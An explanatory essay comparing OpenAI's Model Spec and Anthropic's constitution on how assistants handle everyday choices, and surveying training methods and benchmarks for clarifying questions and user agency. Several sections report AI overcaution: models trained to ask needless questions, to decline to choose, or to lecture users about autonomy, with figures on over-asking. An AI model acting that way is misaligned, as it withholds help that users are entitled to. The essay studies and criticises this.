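A new part of the Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers memories, earlier chats, files and the results of tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a guide for German IT professionals, sets out its main principles:

- The model shouldn't use or mention something merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it or that it will reach the wrong people.
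- A request made in one situation is not a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded.
- Preferences it infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong, it should state its assumption or ask.
- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately, and it shouldn't claim to have saved or forgotten something if it doesn't know.

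These principles rule out the note "User is vegan" for someone who once asked for a vegan recipe. They don't specify how many requests it takes for a pattern to count as a preference. Eight burgers in ten weeks are good evidence that the assistant can use, as long as it remembers that the user never said "I like burgers".

An explicit instruction to order a burger also outranks anything the assistant has inferred about healthy eating. The user's wish to eat less takeaway is harder to classify, because they stated it themselves. It makes more sense to treat it as information to weigh against everything else the assistant knows, since people mention many goals they don't want anyone to enforce. If it were an instruction, it would outrank the pattern in their orders, and the assistant should avoid takeaway every Friday until they withdrew it.

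A user who says "don't let me order takeaway on Fridays" has clearly given an instruction. In the 2025 version, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level if they conflict, so "Order me a burger" on a Friday would cancel the ban. The same version also tells the model to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and the spirit of this one is that the assistant should resist. The two principles lead to opposite replies, and either is defensible.

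Mowshowitz and Cornelißen also differ in emphasis in their accounts of the context section. In Mowshowitz's account, the model should work what it knows into the reply silently or naturally where it can. Cornelißen stresses openness, because users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. An assistant can do both by considering whether the user might want to correct the fact it is relying on. It can leave out fish without comment for someone who has said they hate it, but if it avoids takeaway because of an old goal, it should briefly say so.

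An assistant should also consider who will read what it writes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. The same applies if she asks the model to choose a restaurant for the team and write the invitation. It can rule out a sushi bar because she is pregnant, but the invitation shouldn't give that reason.

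### What changed from the 2025 version

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three general principles: helpfulness and freedom, minimising harm, sensible defaults | Five values |
| Agency | Part of the aim to maximise users' autonomy | A value of its own, with a new default |
| Context | General advice to consider background and user history | A subsection on memories and inferences |
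| Side effects, such as spending money | Root level | User level |
| Style | Detailed guidance | Mostly retired, so style adapts to the user |

OpenAI's 2025 rules already covered much of what an assistant needs to choose a user's dinner. When a request was unclear, OpenAI told the model to give a safe guess if it could, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It also told the model to avoid trivial questions and assume that users wanted roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. That supports answering "Lentil curry, 25 minutes" rather than asking about spice levels. In Mowshowitz's summary of the new version, the model should cover all the possibilities if a question is ambiguous. For dinner, "omelette if you've got eggs, otherwise soup" should be enough, without a list of ten dishes.

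The 2025 version also covered purchases. The user and the model had to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which set what the model could do, how much it could spend and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books anything. The model had to stay within the agreed scope even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest. But OpenAI also warned against asking for too many confirmations, because users may learn to approve everything without reading. An agent with permission to spend $25 on dinner could therefore order without checking each dish, but it couldn't spend $32 to order from a better restaurant.

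Moving this rule from root to user level seems to loosen it, since a user can now, in principle, tell the model to disregard side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, found no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for choosing dinner, since under the old version a user could have agreed to a generous budget.

OpenAI's removal of its style guidance probably affects everyday choices more. If style follows the user's preferences, someone who types five words should get a short reply. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which were about more than style. Someone asking which curry to make may not notice that those sections are gone, but a person in distress might.

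The new text also keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. So if a user asks whether a pair of expensive headphones is worth buying and obviously hopes it is, the model should still mention the poor microphone.

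### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. In the post introducing its constitution, Anthropic explains that firm rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore reserves what it calls *hard constraints* for some especially high-stakes behaviour and otherwise wants Claude to apply broad principles with judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

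Three of the constitution's principles bear on everyday choices. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It should care about their long-term well-being as well as what they want at the moment. And it should avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

What to eat on a Friday is plainly the user's decision, so Claude should help with the burger. Under the constitution, when a legal activity is dangerous only to the person doing it, Claude has to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally favour autonomy. This reasoning covers choices as dangerous as a risky sport, so it surely covers eating a burger.

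Care for a user's well-being gives Claude a reason to remember the takeaway goal, but it doesn't determine when Claude should bring it up. A caring friend might mention the goal once and then drop it, or never mention it, on the view that an adult can already see that a burger conflicts with it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude for the reasons they return to a trusted person who cares about them, not out of compulsion, and most people would stop returning to a friend who commented on every meal.

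The principle on reliance helps most with the fortieth dinner request. Anthropic notes that someone who wants help with code may not want to learn to code, though some people do. Similarly, someone who asks what to have for dinner usually just wants a suggestion, and Claude shouldn't turn the request into a lesson in decision-making. But Claude often can't know what a user would endorse on reflection. Users may not know either, since the donors in Cheng and colleagues' study were surprised by their own habits.

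Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter. They mainly list harmful material that the app should not produce, such as instructions for self-harm, and have little bearing on everyday choices such as what to have for dinner.

| Situation | Under the Model Spec | Under Claude's constitution | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just pick dinner for me" | Make a sensible guess | Help without a lesson | Curry or burgers |
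| "Order me a burger" | Follow the instruction | Respect the user's decision | Whether to mention takeaway |
| One vegan request last month | Don't treat it as a lasting preference | Use judgment | When a pattern becomes a preference |
| Fortieth request for dinner | Follow the request and support the user's agency | Help if they would endorse the habit | How the assistant could tell |

The two documents mostly lead to the same replies. An assistant that followed either one would name a dish when asked and order the burger when told to. They also leave mostly the same questions open, especially the question of when to mention a goal the user hasn't brought up that evening.

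### Examples that are too easy

Good examples can make up for vague principles in a specification. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Model Spec is that many of its new examples have *overdetermined* answers, meaning that several considerations lead to the same reply, so the examples don't show a reader or a model what to do when those considerations conflict.

In OpenAI's example, an agent normally pays bills automatically but asks the user first when a supplier's bank details have changed. Changed details are a common sign of fraud, the money may be hard to recover, and the question takes a few seconds to answer. Any one of these reasons would justify asking. A model can't learn from this example whether to ask when a trusted restaurant has raised the price of the usual order by $3, because the reasons for and against asking are both weak.

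Easy examples are still useful because they set a minimum that everyone can agree on, and a model that fails one has clearly gone wrong. A hard example also commits the developer to an answer that many users may dislike. The 2025 version included at least one harder case, in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A plain "no" is honest but could spoil the story if a child is listening, so OpenAI preferred a reply that avoids a direct answer. Even readers who disagree with that choice learn something about how OpenAI weighs honesty against tact.

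A model would probably learn the most about everyday choices from pairs of examples that differ in one fact. In one example, the user said yesterday that they wanted less takeaway, and the assistant suggests curry. In the other, they said it eight months ago and have happily ordered burgers ever since, so the assistant suggests burgers. A model trained only on the first example might learn to always promote the healthier dish.

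### A draft rule for everyday choices

The following rule is an illustration, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses it.

> When a user asks the assistant to make an everyday choice, it names one option that fits what it knows about them and that they can easily turn down. It doesn't ask a question first, unless an exception applies, and it doesn't remind them that the choice is theirs. If one of their goals affected the pick, it briefly says so. If they ask for something else, the assistant helps them get that without comment.

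There are four exceptions:

- **Allergy:** The assistant avoids anything that it knows the user or a guest is allergic to. If it doesn't know and the dish contains a common allergen such as peanuts, it asks or picks another dish.
- **High cost:** If a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, it asks the one question most likely to change the pick. It gets approval for the total before it pays, unless the user has already set a limit that covers it.
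- **Another person affected:** It asks what the user knows about that person's needs or wishes, and it keeps the user's private information out of anything the other person will see. If the user has no time or no idea, it picks anyway.
- **Signs of distress:** It answers the small question first and then asks how the user is.

Most of this rule would fit at the guideline level, where a user could change it just by saying "give me some options." The allergy exception should be harder to override. A user who writes "anything, I don't care" probably isn't thinking about a guest's peanut allergy, so the assistant shouldn't take the remark as permission to ignore it.

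Three hard cases show how the rule would work when the considerations conflict:

1. The Friday user types "just pick dinner for me, there's nothing in". Three weeks ago they said that they wanted less takeaway. The assistant should suggest burgers from the usual place. The user asked for less takeaway, which doesn't rule out tonight's, and a tired person is unlikely to go out for lentils. It could add an offer to put something easy on the shopping list for next Friday. If the user had said "no takeaway this month", it should suggest eggs and bread from the nearest shop instead.

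2. A user who once wrote "don't let me order takeaway on Fridays" now writes "order me a burger". The assistant should reply, "You asked me to stop you on Fridays. Do you still want it?" If the answer is yes, it should place the order. It can't tell a lapse from a change of plan, such as a friend coming round, and the user can. If the original instruction had included "even if I argue", the assistant would have a much better case for declining until Saturday. The user would still be free to ring the restaurant.

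3. On the fortieth evening in a row, a user writes "I can't decide anything any more, just pick dinner". They may be exaggerating, as people do when they are hungry, or they may be in real trouble. The assistant should answer, "Omelette. Is it just dinner, or has everything felt like that lately?" Someone who is fine can ignore the question and start cooking. If they reply that it's only dinner, the assistant should believe them and not ask again the next time they use the phrase. If they had also mentioned that they hadn't eaten since yesterday, it should still suggest the omelette, but it should stay with the second question for longer.

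## How can a model be trained to handle these requests?

A developer can put a rule like the one above into the instructions a model reads before every chat, but most of a model's habits come from training. Much of this is *preference training*, which adjusts a model so that it favours replies that raters prefer. It usually works like this:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request.
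2. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, choose the better reply.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual version, a reply that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time.
4. The main model writes many new replies, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model.

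### Why raters reward confident answers

Raters judge a reply without seeing its consequences. Suppose a user asks for headphones. One reply recommends a pair and gives three good reasons, while another asks whether the user wants them for calls or for flights. The recommendation looks more complete, and the rater won't find out whether the headphones suit the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request because raters, who don't see what happens next, prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to questions.

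Some evidence supports this. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites research that links preference training to fewer follow-up questions. Cheng and colleagues tested several models on the same requests and found that large commercial models generally gave more oracular responses than small open ones, though these models differ in much more than their preference training.

When a user asks what to have for dinner, raters' preference for a definite answer probably does more good than harm. It does more harm when problems appear later. A user may take weeks to regret buying a poor microphone, and dependence, if it develops at all, might take a year of weekly requests. A rater comparing two replies can't see either problem. Reward models can have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested one that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies,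 and it still sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a response. A rater might read, for example, that the buyer returned the headphones after colleagues complained about the sound. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were more useful than those trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The method should work well for a single purchase, but simulating a year of dinner requests would be much harder. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss effects that build up over a long time.

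### Training a model to decide less

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce oracular responses directly. Their first method required no training. They added a note to each request to indicate whether the user wanted to work the matter out themselves, get an answer as quickly as possible, or build lasting understanding. They tested the notes on three commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four small open models, using requests that had originally received oracular responses.

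The note about working it out consistently reduced oracular responses, the note about understanding reduced them slightly, and the note about a quick answer increased them. A vaguer instruction to think about the user's most likely long-term goals made no significant difference.

The researchers also let each model choose one of the three goals before it replied. The commercial models assumed that the user wanted a fast answer in 49% to 58% of cases, and the open models in 0% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues think this may help explain why the commercial models are more oracular. But the figures don't show which models guessed better, because the researchers couldn't ask the people who wrote the messages. Someone who writes "just pick dinner for me" clearly wants a fast answer, and a model that almost never assumes this would be little help to tired people. But a fast answer is probably not what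 someone wants when they write "just tell me whether to leave my job". A good model would tell these two requests apart, which can't be measured by an overall percentage.

The second method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the model itself on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Cheng and colleagues took requests that had received oracular responses and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each. They then trained the four open models on 6,821 examples, each with the new reply as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one.

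DPO compares the model with a copy of itself from before training. Suppose the model is now *a* times as likely as the copy to write the preferred reply, and *b* times as likely to write the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log [(*a*/*b*)<sup>β</sup> / (1 + (*a*/*b*)<sup>β</sup>)],

where β is a constant that the developer sets. At the start, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the fraction in the square brackets is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the preferred reply four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *a*/*b* is 8. The fraction rises to about 0.74 and the loss falls to 0.30. As *a*/*b* grows, there is less and less to gain from increasing it further. With a larger β this point comes sooner, which keeps the model closer to the original.

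The formula contains no information about why one reply is better. If the preferred reply is always the less decisive one, the model learns to be less decisive.

DPO reduced oracular responses about as much as the notes did, but the models whose oracular responses fell the most got the lowest marks from an automatic quality scorer. Cheng and colleagues argue that such scorers reward immediate help, and that the DPO models lost marks partly because they asked more clarifying questions. That is plausible, but some replies may simply have been worse.

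The crowdworkers mentioned earlier, who favoured decisive replies except when asked about forming their own view, were comparing the original replies with the DPO ones. Each person judged ten pairs, and neither preference was strong. Those asked which reply they preferred picked the DPO one 46% of the time, and a separate group, asked about forming their own view, picked it 53% of the time. The second result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and the test appears to have treated each person's ten answers as if they came from ten people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

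As it stands, this training doesn't suit a request to pick dinner. Such a request would have entered the training data only if the original reply had settled the matter, for example by naming a dish, and DPO would then have taught the model to avoid that reply. The same training could be useful for a question about leaving a partner. Cheng and colleagues complain that developers don't distinguish requests that need immediate help from those where holding back would help more, but their own training pairs don't make this distinction either. A developer could first sort requests by stakes, then mark the decisive reply as preferred for everyday choices. The notes about goals are easier to adapt, because an app can add "the user wants a quick answer" to dinner requests and leave it out elsewhere.

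### Scoring the whole conversation

A developer can also score a reply by how the conversation turns out. Zhang and colleagues did this with ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football". If the model asks which sport the user means, several simulated users reply, each with their own interpretation, and the model then answers each one. The preferred first reply is the one that gets the most users the answer they wanted. In a tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Models trained this way scored about 5% higher on a measure of how well their answers matched what users expected, and were about 3% more accurate in judging when to ask.

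This tie-break gives almost no weight to the effort of answering a question. Suppose nine out of ten users want curry and one wants pasta. If the assistant asks "curry or pasta?", all ten get what they want, so asking ranks above immediately answering "curry", even though nine of them would have got curry without the question.

In STaR-GATE, a small model learns to ask better questions by practising on another model that plays a person with a detailed profile. The small model is given only a request, such as one for a pasta recipe, and asks up to three questions. GPT-4, which has the profile, writes an ideal answer. From ten conversations, Andukuri and colleagues kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, trained the small model on it, and repeated the process.

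After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With other models playing the users, the best results were 62% and 65%. Training the model on GPT-4's ideal answers led it to invent facts about users, because those answers relied on details that had never come up in the conversation. For example, a dinner assistant trained this way might say "since you love coriander" to a user who had never mentioned it.

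*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated the next few turns after each possible reply. It scored the resulting conversation on success at the task and an AI judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, with a deduction for the amount of text. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%.

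Writing a personal statement benefits from discussion much more than choosing dinner does. Participants also had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so the results can't show how people would react to an assistant that decided immediately. A reward for engagement could penalize a good short answer like "Lentil curry, 25 minutes" because it ends the conversation. For everyday choices, a developer should remove the engagement reward and keep the deduction for text.

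Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, rewarded a model for asking about what mattered. They removed up to 15 details from the full description of a picture, and the model tried to recover them by questioning a simulated user. Training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%, with the same number of questions. When the model couldn't ask any questions, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

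The researchers then had 76 people describe pictures to the original and trained models and answer the models' questions for as long as they liked. The trained model's pictures were closer to the ones people described, and people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner, although each question was about 21 words longer.

These participants could look at the target picture throughout, but the Friday user may have no particular dinner in mind. Pranav M R and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to preferences that are uncertain or still changing, or to decisions that users want the assistant to make. Their method seems better suited to someone buying headphones, who often knows how they will use them but hasn't said so.

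All of these methods depend on how realistic the simulated users are. A model told to play a user tends to be cooperative and clear, so it would answer five questions about spice without complaint. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model did about as well as the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots won 58%.

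In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulators to write messages that an AI judge can't distinguish from a real user's. A realistic simulator of someone asking what to have for dinner should sometimes reply "I don't care, just pick", or stop replying.

### Training on principles and character

A pair of replies shows a model which one is better but not why. If "lentil curry" is the preferred reply, the model could learn to do what users ask, to keep its answers short or to favour lentils. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which lesson a model learns by first training it on synthetic documents that discussed a behaviour specification, before the usual training on examples. Two models given the same training on examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification their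 documents discussed. A developer might use such documents to explain that the assistant names a dish because the user asked it to, and that it would have named a burger just as readily for someone with no goal about takeaway.

Explaining the reasons also seems to help in Anthropic's own training. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that examples of good behaviour are often not enough. Its best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or from training it on richer descriptions of its character. Useful material included documents about the constitution, stories about AIs that behave admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone in a difficult ethical situation. These improved Claude's behaviour even in tests that looked very different from the training material. But the tests dealt with serious misconduct by AI agents,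 and a model that avoids such misconduct may still be bad at everyday judgements, such as when to mention takeaway.

Developers say fairly little about how they use their specifications in training. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to make intended behaviour explicit "not just inside our training process" but also in a form that the public can read and debate. In these statements, neither company says how many training examples concern small decisions or what instructions raters receive about them.

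### One training example

A training pair for the Friday user might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What the assistant knows | The user said three weeks ago that they want less takeaway. They have ordered burgers on eight of the last ten Fridays. There are lentils in the cupboard. |
| Request | "Just pick dinner for me" |
| Preferred reply | "Lentil curry, since you wanted less takeaway. It takes 25 minutes. If you'd rather have a burger, just say." |
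| Rejected reply | "Only you know what you need tonight. Would you like something quick, something healthy or something comforting?" |
| Reason | The user asked for a decision. The preferred reply makes one, explains where it came from and is easy to turn down. The rejected reply gives the work back, and the answer probably wouldn't change the pick. |

The two replies are about the same length, so the model can't learn to prefer shorter text from this pair. The developer can give raters the reason as a guide, or train the model to produce it.

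A score for the whole conversation would lead to the same preference if it counted the user's effort. Suppose the score is the value of the result minus 1 for each extra message the user has to write. With the figures from the earlier calculation, picking dinner at once scores 9.6 on average, and asking a question that settles the choice scores 9. For headphones, where a return subtracts 15, picking scores 94 on average and asking scores 99. The same score favours a pick for dinner and a question for headphones, so neither needs a separate rule. If the score left out the user's effort, asking would score 10 for dinner, and the model would learn to ask every user a question.

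A single preference pair could still teach the model to name a dish whatever the user says, so the training data also needs pairs that rank the decisive reply lower.

| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "What could I have for dinner?" | "Omelette, lentil curry or the soup in the freezer." | "Lentil curry." |
| "I want to get better at planning meals. Where do I start tonight?" | "What have you got that needs using up?" | "Lentil curry." |
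| "Just tell me whether to leave my job" | "What's made you think about leaving?" | "Yes, leave." |

### When the training goes too far

Training a model to ask when a request is unclear can also make it ask when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short texts, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But the share of unambiguous questions that it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

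Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If 20 out of 100 requests are ambiguous, the trained model asks roughly seven more useful questions and 14 more needless ones. If 50 are, it asks roughly 18 more useful questions and nine more needless ones. Needless questions are a bigger problem with dinner requests, nearly all of which are ambiguous in the sense that many answers would fit. A model that asked about every ambiguous request would question the Friday user every week.

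Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues also told an untrained model to ask follow-up questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied booking agents that received users' replies with some sentences missing. A prompt made the agents ask five times as often when something was missing, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points. Asking once at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time.

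One remedy is to penalize the model for each question it asks. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes a reward for research assistants that gives finding out what the user needs a weight of 1, then deducts 0.04 for each question and a further 0.08 for repeating a question or asking several at once. A penalty of 0.04 per question suits a long research report but is too low for choosing dinner. In the earlier figures, a dinner that suits the user is worth only 4 more than one that doesn't, and answering a question subtracts 1, so the penalty should be nearer 0.25.

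A model can also lose the ability to choose. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on good questions, it stopped answering and kept asking more. They prevented this by ending each training conversation with the model's own answer. For everyday choices, many of those answers should pick a single option, because a model can ask a good question and still respond with a list.

The trained model could learn to lecture users about autonomy from the preferred replies in its training data. A model asked to rewrite "Lentil curry" less decisively can offer several dishes, ask a question, or explain why the decision belongs to the user. If enough preferred replies contain that explanation, the trained model may repeat it when users ask what to have for dinner. To counter this, the developer can include pairs in which "Lentil curry" is preferred to "Lentil curry, but remember that making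 your own choices builds confidence". But if there are too many of these pairs and none about serious decisions, the model could tell people to leave their jobs with no explanation.

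## How can the behaviour be tested?

Unlike an arithmetic problem, "just pick dinner for me" has no right answer to check the assistant's reply against. Lentil curry suits only some users, and even they might not enjoy it every Friday. A test therefore has to look at how the assistant chose and what happened afterwards. Cheng and colleagues similarly want developers to evaluate how replies to personal questions influence people, as well as whether the replies are correct.

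Some replies are plainly wrong, such as suggesting peanut noodles to a user with a peanut allergy. A developer can check for this error automatically.

### Grading replies with another model

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. The test covers six behaviours and works like this:

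1. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 writes 3,000 messages from imaginary users. It gets instructions, a few examples written by people, and a random detail about the situation, such as a choice between two job offers.
2. GPT-4.1 rates the messages, and the researchers keep the best 2,000.
3. Software sorts these into 500 groups by meaning, and the researchers keep the most typical message from each group.
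4. The assistant replies once to each message.
5. Another model, OpenAI's o3, grades the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault on a list, down to a minimum of zero. The assistant's score is its average, as a percentage.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Most serious fault | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for advice but leaves out something essential | Asking nothing | 24.2% |
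| Avoid value manipulation | Has to choose between an unusual value and a more practical option | Pressing the user to drop the value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | Repeating it as fact | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Making the decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Giving the answer | 33.5% |
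| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a friendship or professional relationship | Agreeing to it | 33.0% |

The averages cover 25 models released up to August 2025. Twelve scored below 10% for asking clarifying questions, but four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

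Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

Sturgeon and colleagues later ran a smaller check on nine models from 2026, with 100 messages for each behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 73% and 71% across the six behaviours, while the other seven, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged between 31% and 44%. The check didn't include GPT-6 models. They also report the ordinary scores only as averages over all six behaviours, so we can't tell from them whether newer models ask more questions than GPT-5 did.

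This check was mainly meant to measure how much a developer's instructions matter. Scores for deferring important decisions were 30 points higher on average with instructions to support the user's autonomy than with instructions to follow requests directly. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap was 51 points. The autonomy instruction explicitly included not taking control of important decisions, so part of the gap shows only that the models followed it. Even so, a delivery company could change its assistant's behaviour considerably with a sentence or two of instructions, so a test of the underlying model may reveal little about the company's app.

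The researchers also had 468 people grade some of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 for agreement with the average human grade, while individual people scored only 0.32 for agreement with the average of the others. This is a good result for o3, but it also shows how much people disagree about what supports someone's agency.

### High scores for unhelpful replies

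The instructions for writing the clarifying-question messages include "where to eat dinner" as a sample problem. If o3 graded "Lentil curry, 25 minutes" as a reply to the Friday user, it would give zero because the reply contains no question. "What cuisine would you like?" would probably get about 4 points, after deductions for missing the most important fact and not explaining why the answer matters, even though most tired people would prefer the curry reply.

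Sturgeon and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful single reply to a delay. The researchers warn developers not to treat the results as a leaderboard or try to maximise the scores. They also asked for messages in which the missing fact was extremely obvious, and the Friday message may not qualify.

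For everyday choices, the larger problem is that the benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant asks questions or defers decisions when it shouldn't. An assistant that questioned everybody could score very well on clarifying questions, and one that never decided anything could score very well on deferring important decisions. A fair test also needs requests that the assistant should simply answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports both how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. It also counts conversations in which the model asks another question after it has everything it needs.

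The booking agents mentioned earlier gained little from asking more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in software tasks. As models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

The value manipulation messages are the closest to the Friday user's burger. In one example, someone who insists on hexagonal furniture can take out a loan to buy a set for $18,700 or buy an ordinary set for $8,500. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on these messages, at 25.1%. A model that leaves a career decision to the user might therefore still press them to have a salad. But a good friend might also argue against the loan, so a developer would need to test the burger case separately.

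### Counting oracular replies

Cheng and colleagues used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label each reply as oracular or not, and gave it a definition and some examples. If a user asks whether to do a PhD, a reply that advises them to do one is oracular, even if it supports the advice with facts. A reply that describes PhD programmes and leaves the decision open is not oracular.

To check the judge, two people labelled replies as well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

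κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

The judge's kappa was 0.64 with one person and 0.66 with the other, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.72. If everyone labels half of the replies as oracular, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.64 means that the judge and the person agree on 82% of replies, and 0.72 means that the two people agree on 86%. The judge is nearly as consistent as a second person, which is good enough for comparing models over thousands of replies but not for deciding whether a particular reply went wrong. The choice of judge matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lower kappas with the same two people, at 0.52 and 0.59.

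A low share of oracular replies isn't always good. The Friday user asked for a decision, yet "Lentil curry" counts as oracular and "Only you can know what you really need tonight" doesn't. The judge also has only two labels, so it can't distinguish a pick that invites the user to say no from one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that replies fall on a spectrum, but they don't say which questions people may reasonably leave to an assistant.

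A developer could still use the judge by reporting scores for dinner and career questions separately. Otherwise a model that picks dinners and helps people think about their jobs could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

### Measuring what people can do alone

Labels on replies also can't show whether users are losing the ability to choose. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring how well the person does alone (*Q<sub>H</sub>*), how well the AI does alone (*Q<sub>A</sub>*) and how well they do together (*Q<sub>HA</sub>*). They combine these into several measures, including:

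- **Amplification index:** (*Q<sub>HA</sub>* − the better of *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>A</sub>*) / the better of *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>A</sub>*. It is positive if the two do better together than either does alone.
- **Dependency ratio:** *Q<sub>A</sub>* / *Q<sub>HA</sub>*. A value near 1 means that the AI could have done about as well without the person.
- **Drift rate:** the change in *Q<sub>H</sub>* divided by the time between two "AI-off" tests, in which the person works without help.

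In the earlier example of a user who gets out of practice, choosing dinner alone was worth 8 at first and 6.5 after a year, while asking the assistant was worth 8.4. If a dish the assistant chose without the user's input would be worth 8, the amplification index is (8.4 − 8) / 8 = 0.05 and the dependency ratio is 8 / 8.4, or about 0.95. Both are the same after a year because the assistant is as good as before. The user's decline shows up only in the drift rate, which is (6.5 − 8) / 12 = −0.125 points a month.

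The dependency ratio is less useful here. Di Santi and Florida suggest that values between 0.8 and 1 carry a risk of delegation, but someone who asks an assistant to pick dinner wants to delegate. They have also tested their measures only in a computer simulation.

*Offloading Score* (2026) measures how much of a task people hand over to a tool. It estimates the steps a person would have taken without the tool, then calculates the share that the tool saved. If choosing dinner without help means checking the cupboard, thinking of dishes, comparing them and deciding, a user who only checks the cupboard has handed over three of the four steps, for a score of 0.75. In a study of 40 programmers, the score detected 43% more reliance when people were short of time, while measures based on usage or self-reports found no clear difference. A high score only shows that the assistant saved effort, so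 a developer would also need to test users without the assistant to find out whether they had lost any ability.

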